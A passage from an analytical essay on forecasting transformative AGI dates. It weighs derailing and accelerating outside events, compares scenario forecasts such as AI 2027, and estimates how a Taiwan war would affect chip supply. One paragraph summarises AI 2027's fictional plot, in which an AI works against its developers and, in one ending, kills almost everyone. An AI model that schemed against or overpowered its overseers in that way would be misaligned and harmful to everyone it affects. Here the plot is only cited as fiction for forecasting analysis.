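0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.40 + 0.02 + 0.07 = 49%

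Counting accelerating disruptions as well as delaying ones restores five of the six points she had subtracted. A disruption is as likely as before and would have a large effect either way, but the two effects mostly cancel out in the average. Her 49% is also less settled than it looks, because she would move to 20% if she learned that a delaying disruption was coming and to 70% if she learned that an accelerating one was.

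Sanders answered many of the comments. He conceded to another critic that the odds of a derailment over Taiwan might be too high, because he and Allyn-Feuer had relied too much on where companies make chips today. He asked the first commenter for rough odds that an invasion of Taiwan would make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely. The commenter guessed 20%, with higher odds if the war began by about 2030 and odds near zero if it began in 2041. The timing matters because new factories and research programmes take years to produce results, while a blockade does damage immediately. The commenter then asked what odds Sanders would give and how different odds would change the model, but Sanders's next reply addressed other points.

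If one disruption in five speeds up AI, the forecast is 46%, as in the earlier example about war, so the commenter's guess adds only two points. But the guess is only about whether a disruption would speed up AI or delay it. A forecaster also has to estimate how much a war would speed up AI if it did.

### Rerailment

Another commenter proposed a different structure for the whole calculation, with three estimates:

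- the chance that AI is on track for transformative AGI by 2043 if nothing extreme happens
- the chance of derailment if AI is on track
- the chance of "rerailment" if AI is not on track

A rerailment is an event as extreme as a derailment that puts AI on track for a date it would otherwise have missed. The commenter suggested three. Countries might race towards AGI as they once raced to build nuclear weapons or reach the Moon. A superintelligent AGI might cost too much to replace workers but be good enough at science to make key breakthroughs. Very fast economic growth might greatly increase investment in AGI. The commenter chose these events to resemble the derailments as closely as possible. For example, if a depression can derail AGI by cutting investment, a boom should be able to rerail it by raising investment.

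Suppose that each of the three has a 5% chance of rerailing AGI. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

The 99% of futures that are off track now contribute to the total, along with the 1% that are on track:

0.99 × 14% + 0.01 × 38% ≈ 14%

This is more than thirty times the original 0.4%. Even if each event has only a 1% chance of rerailing AGI, the total is about 3%, roughly eight times the original. Sanders replied that he and Allyn-Feuer hadn't explicitly given such scenarios any probability. He said that doing so leads to much higher numbers and that it was "very reasonable to do so".

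The result changes so much because the original calculation assigns no chance of rerailment to the off-track futures, which make up 99% of all futures. A 0.4% chance of rerailment would double the headline forecast of 0.4%, while removing all five derailments would raise it only to 1%. For a forecast this low, it therefore matters more whether accelerating events have any chance at all than whether the chance of a derailing war is 30% or 10%.

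The 5% figures were only an illustration, and there are good reasons to question them. Each is the chance that an event happens and also brings about AGI by 2043 in a future that would otherwise miss that date. A race between countries may be very likely, and may even have begun, but that doesn't make a rerailment likely.

The commenter also combined the three chances as if the events were independent, but a race between countries would probably bring an investment boom. If the three events always happened together, the chance of rerailment would be 5% and the total about 5%.

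There may be some double counting too. Sanders wrote in another reply that he and Allyn-Feuer assumed early forms of AGI would rapidly speed up progress and investment, which made their forecasts for later steps much more optimistic. Their 1% may therefore already include part of the effect of breakthroughs from an expensive AGI and of a boom caused by AI itself. Counting only the race between countries again gives a total of about 5%.

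After these corrections, the total is still more than ten times 0.4%. A stronger reason to doubt the 5% is that, in this forecast, AGI is usually far from being on track.

### A formula for both directions

The commenter's structure works for any forecast. Let T be the chance that AI is on track for the date if nothing extreme happens, d the chance of derailment if it is on track, and r the chance of rerailment if it isn't. Then

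P(AGI by the date) = T(1 − d) + (1 − T)r

A future that is on track to reach AGI in time will do so unless something derails it. An off-track future can still get there, but only if something puts it back on track. A forecaster who lists only derailments is assuming that the probability of getting back on track, r, is zero.

The table applies the discussion's figures, a 62% chance of derailment and a 14% chance of rerailment, to forecasters with very different views of the technology.

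| On track if nothing extreme happens | Counting derailments only | Counting rerailments only | Counting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 15% | 14% |
| 50% | 19% | 57% | 26% |
| 90% | 34% | 91% | 36% |

Derailments can only affect futures that are on track, so they remove T × d, which is less than a point in the top row and 56 points in the bottom row. Rerailments can only affect the other futures, so they add (1 − T) × r, which is 14 points in the top row and about one in the bottom row. The less likely someone thinks AGI is by the date, the more accelerating events matter to their estimate and the less derailments do.

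The two effects cancel out when T × d equals (1 − T) × r, which with these figures is when T is 18%. A forecaster who starts below 18% should raise her forecast after counting both kinds of event, and one who starts above it should lower hers.

AI Impacts' 2024 survey gives high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2042 if no major negative disruption happens, which is close to the middle row. On these numbers, starting from that figure and ignoring derailments gives an estimate 31 points too high, while ignoring rerailments gives one 7 points too low. Adding the 7 points may double count, though, because some respondents may already have allowed for a crash programme or a boom.

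The formula gives the same answer as the weighted sum in the example of the two-sided disruption. As before, a harmful disruption derails three in five of the on-track futures. It is now only 10% likely, which makes d 6%. A helpful one raises the chance from 50% to 70%, so it rerails two in five of the off-track futures, and r is 4%. The forecast is

0.5 × 0.94 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 47% + 2% = 49%

So a war can add to both d and r. A forecaster who lists wars only as derailments assumes that no war would rescue an off-track future.

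### How far off track

The table holds d and r fixed while T changes, though any sensible forecaster would adjust them too. With those values of d and r, the formula can only give answers between 14% and 38%, whatever the forecaster thinks of the technology.

The commenter who proposed rerailment anticipated this problem. If the chance of being on track is only 1%, most on-track futures will be barely on track, so a modest setback is enough to derail them. Many of the others will miss 2043 by decades, and only an enormous acceleration could bring them back on track. The commenter agreed that this follows from the paper's estimates, but answered that even a very low chance of rerailment would multiply the headline number.

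We can use some of Sanders' other forecasts to check how low that chance should be. He and Allyn-Feuer gave transformative AGI a 0.4% chance by 2043. When a commenter asked about 2053, he guessed about 3% and said he hadn't given it much thought. An event that brings AGI forward by ten years affects the 2043 forecast only in futures where AGI would otherwise have arrived between 2043 and 2053. So even if such an event were certain, it would raise that forecast only from 0.4% to about 3%. If the event had a 5% chance of happening, it would add about 0.1 percentage points.

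To reach 14% on this curve, an event would have to bring AGI forward by 57 years, from 2100 to 2043, in about a third of all futures. Anyone who accepts Sanders' curve should therefore reject the 5% figures. Even 1% for each event is too high for a race that saves ten years, because the resulting 3% is what Sanders would forecast if the ten-year gain were certain.

However, an event might remove one obstacle instead of bringing everything forward by the same amount. The least likely of the ten steps, at 16%, is that AGI costs less than $25 an hour to run. A scientific breakthrough that made this step certain would raise the chance of being on track from about 1% to almost 7%. That would put about 6% of the off-track futures back on track, so a 5% chance of rerailment would require the breakthrough to be nearly certain.

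A breakthrough could do more if it helped with several steps at once. The commenter thought it would, because better algorithms, faster learning, cheaper computation and better robots all looked like parts of a single trend. If so, futures that fail one step mostly fail the others for the same reason, and one large event could make all the steps succeed. The disagreement about rerailment therefore depends partly on whether the steps are separate obstacles.

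Sanders expects developers to need years to build chip factories, collect training data and learn from slow, expensive feedback in the real world. He doubts that the industry would replace today's silicon transistors in less than 15 years, even with the help of superhuman AGI. More money wouldn't shorten all of this work, so a race or a boom that began in the late 2030s would probably come too late to affect a forecast for 2043. He also thinks twenty years may fall just before the steep part of the curve, and he is much more open-minded about AGI within forty, so the same boom would matter more in a forecast for 2063.

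### Uncertainty and very low forecasts

A third commenter thought that disruptions and strange events usually slow technology down, but also tend to raise tiny probabilities because they add uncertainty. For example, suppose an event is certain to happen and is equally likely to bring AGI forward or push it back by ten years. Using Sanders' figures, the chance of AGI by 2043 rises from 0.4% to 3% if the event brings AGI forward, and can't fall below zero if it pushes AGI back. The average is therefore at least 1.5%, almost four times the original chance.

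The reverse happens to a forecaster who thinks AGI by 2043 is very likely. Suppose she sees a 60% chance by 2033, 90% by 2043 and 95% by 2053. The same event would change her 2043 estimate to either 95% or 60%. The average is about 78%, which is below her original 90% because that estimate had much more room to fall than to rise.

So each forecaster has to choose d and r to fit her own curve. Someone who starts at 90% expects AGI years before 2043 in many futures, so a five-year delay often wouldn't push it past that date. In her futures where AGI comes after 2043, it tends to come only slightly after. If she sets d at 20% and r at 30%, the formula gives 75% instead of the 36% in the table. Someone who starts at 1% might keep d at 62% and set r at 0.1%, which gives 0.5%.

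A rerailment chance of about 14% does suit a forecaster in the middle of the range. In the earlier example, a one-in-four chance of a crash programme raised the forecaster's figure from 40% to 50%. If the programme happened, her figure would be 80%, so two thirds of the futures that would otherwise miss the date would meet it. Her r is a quarter of that, or 17%. Accelerating events can multiply a very low forecast many times, but they add the most points to forecasts like hers, where many futures miss the date and many of those miss it narrowly.

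The commenter who proposed rerailment cared little about the difference between less than 1% and 3%, and more about the differences between 3%, 30% and 60%, which depend mainly on the technical and industrial steps. This seems right for forecasts that start near 1%, since no plausible list of accelerating events would bring them to 30%. It is less true for forecasts that start near 50%, which outside events could easily move by ten points or more.

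### Forecasts that give accelerating events a probability

Few published forecasts give accelerating events probabilities of their own. One that comes close is another entry in the contest for which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their paper. It starts from a 24.8% chance of AGI by 2043, a weighted average of four earlier forecasts. It then lists 28 scenarios, 18 that raise the chance of AGI and 10 that lower it, and gives each a probability and a weight for its importance. Its final estimate is about 14%.

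The list includes events in both directions, but most of the entries with a plus sign are technical milestones, such as robots that can handle food in a kitchen (58%) and a new paradigm of AI as important as reinforcement learning (75%). These overlap with the 24.8%, because the four earlier forecasts were mostly about technical progress. The closest entry to an investment boom is a scenario in which AI puts people out of work and companies invest the extra profits in more AI (30%), but that speed-up would come from AI itself rather than from an outside event.

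The entries with a minus sign include more outside events, such as long periods of stagnation or severe recession (36%) and taxes or restrictions on AI products (60%). But the list doesn't include an international race or a state crash programme. Readers also can't tell from a scenario's weight how many years or percentage points it would move a forecast, so they can't use the 30% in their own.

Nuño Sempere's 10% estimate for a sudden jump in AI progress is easier to reuse, but it covers only the technology. A forecaster would still need to estimate how often such a jump would put AGI back on track in futures where it would otherwise be delayed.

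The commenter's three rerailments are the most direct attempt to put probabilities on accelerating events, but they include no counterpart to regulation, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider as likely as war to derail AGI. That counterpart would be a government subsidising AI or making it easier to build power plants and data centres. Giving it the same 5% probability as each of the others would raise the chance of at least one rerailment from 14% to about 19%.

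The same commenter would often leave regulation out of a forecast, to tell people what will happen if nobody acts. This is a sensible use of a conditional forecast, but a crash programme is also a government choice. A forecaster who leaves out new restrictions for this reason should leave out new state support too. Otherwise she is telling people what will happen if governments act only to speed AI up.

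## Outside events in scenario forecasts

Scenario forecasts often include the international races and state crash programmes that most other forecasts leave out. A scenario follows one path from the present to AGI or beyond, and each outside event either happens or doesn't, usually without a stated probability.

Suppose a blockade of Taiwan is 20% likely and would delay AGI by five years. A modeller who runs a simulation 1,000 times can include the blockade in about 200 of the runs, which makes the average date one year later. A scenario writer has to either leave the blockade out, which doesn't change her date, or include it, which makes her date the full five years later.

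Writers tend to choose whatever seems most likely. In his later scenario, *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (2025), Romeo Dean, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, quotes the instructions from a workshop that preceded *AI 2027*. Participants had to write a story such that no similarly detailed story seemed more likely to them. That rule excludes the blockade, because the version without it is four times as likely. It also excludes every other event with less than an even chance, so nothing surprising happens in the resulting story.

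Eli Lifland, another of the writers, described this problem in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. If some extraordinary event has a 3% chance each month, a writer who picks the likeliest outcome every month will never include one. But over two and a half years, roughly the period from the start of *AI 2027* to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.97³⁰ ≈ 60%

Lifland said the team had tried to keep the story from being too normal but probably hadn't gone far enough. He also saw a drawback to adding more extraordinary events, since critics could single out each one as implausible.

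### Events in four scenarios

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. It extends trends in computing power and algorithms to AGI around 2027 and describes how governments would react. *AI 2027* is a story with dated events in which AI surpasses people at every task in 2027. In Dean's scenario, AI takes over all coding at AI companies only in January 2033. *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, published within days of *AI 2027*, keeps most of its technical assumptions but changes the politics.

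| Scenario | Events that slow AI | Events that speed AI up |
|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Rules that hold up new power plants | US government project; all-out Chinese effort |
| *AI 2027* | Limits on chip exports to China; a vote to slow down (one ending) | China pools its companies' research; China steals a US model; the US merges its leading projects (one ending) |
| *A 2032 Takeoff Story* | China's ban on US chips; US limits on solar and wind power; sabotage and a blockade of Taiwan (one branch) | Chinese chip subsidies; theft of chip-making technology |
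| *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* | Trade war and depression; invasion of Taiwan; US cap on chips for AI | China pools its computing power; China steals US models; both countries build giant chip factories |

None of the four scenarios includes a pandemic before AGI arrives, and only one includes an economic depression. Most of the events in the table change which country is ahead, and few change when AGI arrives.

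The pivotal event in *Situational Awareness* is a US government project to build AGI. Aschenbrenner expected the project by 2027 or 2028, once officials understood how close AGI was. Because he expected AGI at about the same time, the project has little effect on his AGI date. He noted that some observers expected China to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, but he extended his trend lines as if no invasion would happen.

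In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads a Chinese rival, DeepCent. Export controls have left China with about 12% of the world's AI computing power. In mid-2026 the Chinese government orders its AI companies to share their research and sends more than 80% of new chips to one site. Officials discuss blockading or invading Taiwan, but in early 2027 China steals OpenBrain's model instead, which cuts OpenBrain's lead to a few months.

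The theft matters because of a vote later that year. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that the AI is working against them, and an employee leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and company leaders then decides whether to slow down, with China close behind. AI eventually kills almost everyone in the ending where the committee keeps racing, while people survive in the one where it slows down. The vote comes too late to affect the date of AGI, because AI has automated all AI research by September 2027, before the two endings diverge, according to Inference Magazine's review, *AI 2027*.

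Lifland told AXRP that the writers had also tried to write a happy ending that didn't depend on solving the problem in two or three months. They had trouble finding one that seemed realistic, because it required geopolitical assumptions they found hard to make.

Outside events have little effect on the date in Dean's scenario either. Coding isn't automated until 2033, mainly because companies struggle to train AI on long, complicated tasks. The scenario then splits according to how quickly AI improves. In the fast branch, superintelligence arrives by the end of the summer, and the only delay is a company's two-month pause to work on safety. The slow branch takes about two and a half years, which gives the United States and China time to sabotage each other's AI companies. In late 2034 China blockades Taiwan and cuts the American supply of new AI chips by 40%. By then China already makes more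 AI computing power than the West, so the blockade widens its lead. China reaches superintelligence in June 2035, with the United States about four months behind.

Slower progress leaves more time for outside events to happen before AGI. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2050 should therefore give a war before AGI a higher probability than one who expects it in 2030, even if they agree about the yearly risk of war.

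*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* is the only scenario in which outside events control the date. A trade war in 2025 grows into a depression, and most AI companies close or fall into severe financial trouble, though OpenBrain still quadruples its computing power that year. In late 2026 China invades Taiwan. Engineers at TSMC, the world's largest chipmaker, destroy their factory to keep China from taking it. The American president then limits the share of chips that OpenBrain may use for itself. Replacement factories will take more than four years to build, so computing power can hardly grow for about five years.

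The loss of the factory matters most, since AI kept improving through the depression, but the earlier events make it worse. The trade war has cut American imports from Taiwan, which gives politicians less reason to defend the island, and the depression has disrupted plans for factories elsewhere. A forecaster who multiplied the probabilities of a depression and a war as if they were independent would miss both links.

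Even in this scenario, the war delays superhuman AI more than it delays AGI. By late 2026 most people in the story agree that AGI exists, and in early 2027 AI is slightly better than people at most tasks on a desktop computer, which is close to doing nearly all the intellectual work people do. The writer calls the story only semi-plausible and ends it in December 2027, years before the new factories open. The *AI 2027* team, which had offered prizes for alternative scenarios, replied that this one ended too soon and asked when AGI would arrive. The story doesn't include a date, so the length of the delay is unknown.

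### Mobilization as a response and a cause

In all four scenarios, governments mobilize for AI in response to earlier developments. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the US government responds to rapid progress in AI. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government acts because it fears falling behind the United States. Dean has China triple its annual spending on chip subsidies, from about $40 billion to $120 billion, after a year of faults in its own chips shows how far behind it is. In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, the United States and China rush to build chip factories because the war has destroyed the one they depended on.

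The mobilization then speeds up AI in the country that mobilizes. This directly affects the date of the first AGI only if that country is ahead or overtakes the leader. DeepCent never overtakes OpenBrain in *AI 2027*, so pooling Chinese research could bring AGI forward only indirectly, because a close rival makes the leader less willing to slow down. In Dean's slow branch, China takes the lead, partly because of its subsidies. In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, China's pooled computers produce a model somewhat better than the country's best human researcher, but the shortage of chips then slows work on its successors.

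A mobilization can also be part of a slowdown. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the United States centralizes its computing power and merges its leading AI projects to give OpenBrain more resources. It also brings in outside researchers to oversee the work.

In these stories, no government speeds up AI by accident while mobilizing for another reason, such as a war over territory that leads to heavy spending on chips. Even in *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, China launches its invasion a year or two earlier than planned because it wants more computing power. Much of the mobilization is therefore close to a built-in speed-up, like the "wake up" threshold in Davidson's model, so a forecaster who uses such a model would be double-counting if they also added these programmes as outside events.

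### The forecast behind *AI 2027*

Five supplements with numerical forecasts accompany *AI 2027*. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the story to make it more engaging, argues in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten that they turn it from a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution". Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) wrote the timelines supplement, *Timelines Forecast*, with help from three professional forecasters at FutureSearch.

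It forecasts when the leading company will have a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task in AI research that the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of the system for each of its human research engineers with 5% of its computing budget.

Lifland and Jurkovic use two models. The time-horizon model extends the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. The gaps model starts from a benchmark of AI research tasks and estimates how long developers would need to overcome each remaining difficulty, such as working in very large codebases. Lifland and Jurkovic assume no large-scale catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, no slowdown by governments or companies, and no significant disruption to supply chains.

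These assumptions are more specific than the "major negative disruption" in the expert surveys, but they too exclude only delays. The gaps model includes one economic limit, which is that computing power grows half as fast from 2029 because investment can't keep rising at the same rate. The slowdown starts on the same date in every simulation, so it can't represent a recession that might or might not happen.

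Lifland and Jurkovic then give an "all-things-considered" forecast, which adjusts for influences outside the models, such as geopolitics and macroeconomics. These are the median years for a superhuman coder, as of April 2025:

| Forecaster | Time-horizon model | Gaps model | All things considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch (three people) | – | 2032 | 2033 |

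The headline forecast therefore allows for outside events, and every median moves later. Lifland's median is one to two years later than in the gaps model, which he trusts more, and the others' medians are about one year later. Lifland and Jurkovic don't break the adjustment down, so readers can't tell how much of it is for war, recession or possible mistakes in the models.

The adjustment could in principle have moved the dates earlier. Accelerating events should most clearly affect the early end of a forecast, but that moved later too. The year by which Lifland and Jurkovic each gave a 10% chance went from 2025 to 2026, and FutureSearch's went from 2026 to 2027. This is weak evidence that the forecasters ignored accelerating events, because a forecast published in April 2025 that already gave a 10% chance by the end of that year had little room to move earlier.

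A modest risk of disruption could account for Lifland's shift. A smooth curve through his published figures for the gaps model gives about a 60% chance of a superhuman coder by mid-2030. A one-in-six chance of an event that ruled one out by then would lower this to 50%. The risk would have to be higher if the event might cause only a short delay, and could be lower if he was also allowing for errors in the model.

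Technical corrections soon had an effect of similar size. In May 2025 Lifland revised both models, mainly to better account for diminishing returns to research. His median moved later by 18 months in the time-horizon model and by 15 months in the gaps model, to March 2030. In April he had reached 2030 only after adjusting for outside influences, but the gaps model now gave that year without that adjustment. He didn't publish a new adjusted date with the revision, so it is unclear whether he would have added another year or two.

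The story in *AI 2027* doesn't use the adjusted forecast. It has AI automate coding in 2027, which the writers considered the most likely year, though their medians were later, as a note added in November 2025 explains. Lifland told AXRP that 2027 was roughly lead writer Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the project began, and that his median had moved later by the time they published. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of work, so the forecast influenced it only slightly and mainly served to explain the team's reasoning. The forecast of computing power came earlier and went into the story almost directly.

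### The forecasts since December 2025

The AI Futures Project replaced these models with the AI Futures Model on 31 December 2025. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Jurkovic all moved their medians later during 2025, towards FutureSearch's. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again in the first quarter of 2026.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published the next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, in August 2026. They added new methods for predicting when AI will automate coding, and clarified that their forecasts are "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". As of early October 2026, this was the latest timelines update in the AI Futures Project's list of posts.

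The condition clearly excludes deliberate slowdowns, such as a law, a treaty or a company's decision to pause. Its effect on other outside events is less clear. A war that destroys chip factories reduces what is technically feasible, so a forecaster could allow for the war and still meet the condition. In a depression, faster progress would remain feasible if companies spent more, so a forecaster who took the condition literally would ignore the depression.

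A literal reading also leaves little room for accelerating events, because a crash programme can't speed up people who are already going as fast as possible. But the spending and research trends behind such a forecast come from companies that compete with each other, and a government that pooled their computers might well exceed those trends. If so, AGI could arrive earlier than forecast.

The April 2025 supplement gave readers both a forecast that assumed no disruptions and one adjusted for possible disruptions. If a forecast assumes that AI development continues at full speed, readers have to make that adjustment themselves, including for a treaty that slows AI down.

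The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes such a treaty in detail. In it, the United States and China act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this rather than predicting it, but thinks it plausible enough to aim for. The ten-year delay is several times as large as the whole adjustment in the 2025 supplement. The condition makes sense for a group that recommends a delay, because it shows policymakers what they would be delaying.

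The August update also estimates that events have moved at about 70–90% of the speed *AI 2027* predicted. At that pace, what the story places at the end of 2027 would happen between early 2028 and early 2029. The estimate is based on what has happened, so it already includes any effect of tariffs, wars and regulation since April 2025.

### Disputes over Taiwan, tariffs and power plants

Several readers of *AI 2027* objected that it leaves out a war over Taiwan, which could begin in 2027. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that 2027 is the centenary of China's army and that frequent exercises around the island could let China move quickly to a full blockade. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* adds that Xi Jinping set 2027 as the deadline for his forces to be able to win a war over Taiwan, but that this doesn't mean China plans to attack that year.

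One reader asked why China wouldn't invade Taiwan if it feared that the United States would build superintelligence first. This objection is stronger than one based on the date because it ties the risk of invasion to events in the story. As OpenBrain's lead grows, China has more reason to attack its chip supply. One possible reply is that stealing OpenBrain's model is cheaper and less dangerous than an invasion, but a stolen model wouldn't give China the chips to run many copies.

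Commenters also disagreed about the tariffs that the United States announced in the same month as *AI 2027*. One expected them to cause a recession that would slow AI for at least a year and perhaps for four or five. Another replied that, unless AGI arrived first, the cost of a single training system would reach a financial limit of about $200 billion between 2027 and 2029, and that progress would then depend on better chips, whatever had happened before. The first commenter accepted that the tariffs themselves would cause only a slight delay, but still worried that a recession would reduce investment.

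Suppose a recession means developers reach the $200 billion spending limit in 2030 instead of 2028. If AGI would otherwise have arrived in 2028, it might come two years late. If AGI needs the chips of 2035, the recession would hardly delay it, because by then developers could spend the same amount on the same chips, assuming the recession doesn't also slow work on chips and algorithms. So people who agree about the recession can disagree about the delay if they expect AGI at different times.

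A reader of Dean's scenario questioned one of its delaying events, the shortage of electricity in the United States. He estimated that running a $20,000 chip almost around the clock in Texas would take only about $500 of solar panels and $3,600 of batteries. Another reader agreed with the calculation but replied that the United States often doesn't let people build power plants where they are needed. On this view, the delay comes from policy, and a government that wanted AI badly enough could remove it.

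Readers also disagreed about how a war over Taiwan would affect the race. One argued that losing the chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea could lead the American and Chinese governments to each merge their own country's AI companies. The merged Chinese project would have about four times DeepCent's earlier computing power, and the American one three times OpenBrain's. The reader thought neither side could then slow down without risking defeat, and both might still reach superhuman AI by 2030.

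## Whether a war would delay AGI or speed it up

War is the first outside event on which the approaches disagree. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count it only as a delay, giving a 40% chance of a war and a 75% chance that it would derail AGI. One team in the 2022 tournament thought that arms races might also speed AI up, and a commenter on their paper guessed that an invasion of Taiwan had a 20% chance of making AGI by 2043 more likely. The best evidence for a delay comes from today's chip industry, and the best evidence for a speed-up comes from research during the Second World War.

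Someone who expects a delay has to show that the loss of chips, power and people would outweigh the extra money and urgency, and that the damage would last until the forecast date. If a war destroys a factory in 2030 and its owners need ten years to replace it, a forecast for 2035 should change a lot, but one for 2060 might not change at all. Someone who expects a speed-up has to show that a government could buy something that AI companies can't already buy, and could get it in time. Extra money wouldn't be enough if the supply of chips couldn't grow, because it would only change who gets them.

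### Taiwan's share of the chips

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies design, produces over 90% of the most advanced chips used in AI, according to DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026). *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026) gives the same share for the most advanced chips in general. Bloomberg Economics (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the world's capacity to make cutting-edge logic chips, the kind that do calculations, at 62%.

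The 62% is Taiwan's share of a broad class of chips, based on 2024 data, while the 90% is TSMC's share of a narrower class, including the chips it makes in Arizona. AI developers buy the most advanced chips, so their loss would probably be closer to 90% than to 62%.

TSMC's lead in contract chipmaking is still growing. Its market share reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

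Production is moving slowly to the United States. TSMC announced a $12 billion factory in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020, and the plan has since grown to $265 billion for ten factories, two packaging plants and a research centre, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). The schedule below combines that report with Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) and Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026).

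| Arizona factory | Technology | State of work in the second half of 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nanometres | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nanometres | Workers installing equipment | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nanometres and a successor | Equipment due in September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth | Not announced | Site preparation | Not announced |
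| Fifth | Not announced | Ground broken on 4 December | Not announced |

UA.News' *TSMC розпочала п’яту фазу чипового кампусу в Аризоні за $265 млрд* (2026) reported from a ceremony in December that Taiwan still makes nearly all of TSMC's 2-nanometre chips (a smaller number means a more advanced chip). Arizona will start making them years after Taiwan did.

Haver Analytics, an economic data firm, doubts that the new factories in the United States, Japan and Germany weaken Taiwan's position at all, because TSMC keeps its most advanced research and its trial production on the island. AI chips also need advanced packaging, which joins several components into one module so they can exchange data quickly. A factory in Phoenix would be of limited use during a blockade of Taiwan if its chips were packaged there. Dependence on Taiwan is falling faster for simpler products. Bloomberg Economics reports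 that losing Taiwan's chips would put up to 1.9 million German cars at risk in 2026, but only about one million in 2030.

### The cost of a blockade or an invasion

Bloomberg Economics describes five ways in which relations across the Taiwan Strait could develop over the next five years. It estimates how each would affect GDP through the chip supply, trade and financial markets. These are its first-year figures for the three paths in which relations get worse:

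| | War between the US and China | Blockade | Higher tensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| World GDP | 9.6% lower | 5.3% lower | 0.2% lower |
| US GDP | 6.6% lower | 3.2% lower | 0.2% lower |
| China's GDP | 11% lower | 8.9% lower | 0.6% lower |
| Output of advanced electronics | 75% lower outside China | 60% lower | No large shortage |
| Likelihood | Low for now | Low | The likeliest of the five |

A 9.6% loss is about $10.6 trillion. The Rhodium Group had earlier estimated that a year-long blockade would cost about $1.6 trillion, according to the Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* That is much less than Bloomberg Economics' estimate of 5.3%, or nearly $6 trillion, but the Rhodium figure covers only the industries that use the chips.

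GDP is a poor guide to the date of AGI. In Davidson's model, a 10% fall in GDP delays AGI by less than two months. The number of chips AI developers would lose, and for how long, matters more. To keep its scenarios comparable, Bloomberg Economics assumes that a blockade lasts a year, but it expects a real one to end much sooner. It thinks a war might last a few months. If the factories survived but had stood idle, exports might take months to restart.

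Replacing destroyed factories would take far longer. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a much more pessimistic one that the world's production of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. Rebuilding would also depend on skilled people, because much of TSMC's advantage reportedly lies in its engineers and in what a small number of them know.

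Developers would keep the chips they already have during a war, unless someone attacked the data centres. Suppose the world's AI computing power would normally double every year, from 100 units to 200 and then 400, with factories adding 100 units in the first year and 200 in the second. If a war removes 62% of the new supply, factories add only 38 and 76 units, and the total after two years is 214. In peacetime the total would have reached 214 after about 1.1 years, so the delay is about 0.9 years. If the war removes 90% of the new supply, the total after two years is 130 and the delay is about 1.6 years.

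The delay would also have a limit if the surviving factories could keep doubling their output. Even if nobody ever replaced Taiwan's factories, total computing power would end up at 38% or 10% of its peacetime path, which puts it 1.4 or 3.3 years behind:

log₂(1 ÷ 0.38) ≈ 1.4 and log₂(1 ÷ 0.10) ≈ 3.3

But the surviving factories probably couldn't keep doubling their output. The first Arizona plant took more than four years from announcement to volume production, and a war would disrupt the trade in equipment and materials that new plants need. If output grew by only 20% a year, the gap would widen every year until someone rebuilt the lost capacity. So whether a war delays AGI by one year or ten depends mainly on how fast the rest of the industry can expand, which nobody has tested.

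A market crash could make the delay longer. Bloomberg Economics warns that American markets and capital spending depend heavily on optimism about AI, and that a crash could push the losses beyond its estimates. If companies stopped buying chips, the shortage would matter less, but AI progress would slow further.

### What extra money could buy

Money probably isn't what limits chip production now. At the December ceremony in Phoenix, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told customers, "I don't have any more wafers to share with you." A wafer is the silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips at once. Early in 2026, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, Wei had told investors that he had asked about power for data centres. The reply was that the cloud companies had planned their electricity supply five or six years earlier, and that the bottleneck was TSMC's silicon.

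A government that doubled spending on AI during a war would at first mostly bid up the price of the same chips. The United States in 1940, by contrast, still had plenty of unused capacity, so new military orders didn't have to take much away from civilians.

A government could still speed up the largest project by pooling chips that already exist. Suppose four American companies have equal numbers of AI chips and the government gives them all to one project. After two years with 62% less new supply, each company's share would be about 53% of what it would have had in peacetime, so the pooled project would have about 2.1 times as many chips as any single company would have had. With 90% less new supply, it would still have 1.3 times as many.

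The best argument that even a war over Taiwan could bring AGI forward is that a government could pool the AI companies' existing chips. But the gain would happen only once, while the shortage of new chips would continue. The companies would already be using their chips for experiments and paying customers, so pooling them would slow other research and cut the revenue that pays for more chips. A government could also pool chips without a war, although a war would make companies and voters much more willing to accept it.

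### Research during the Second World War

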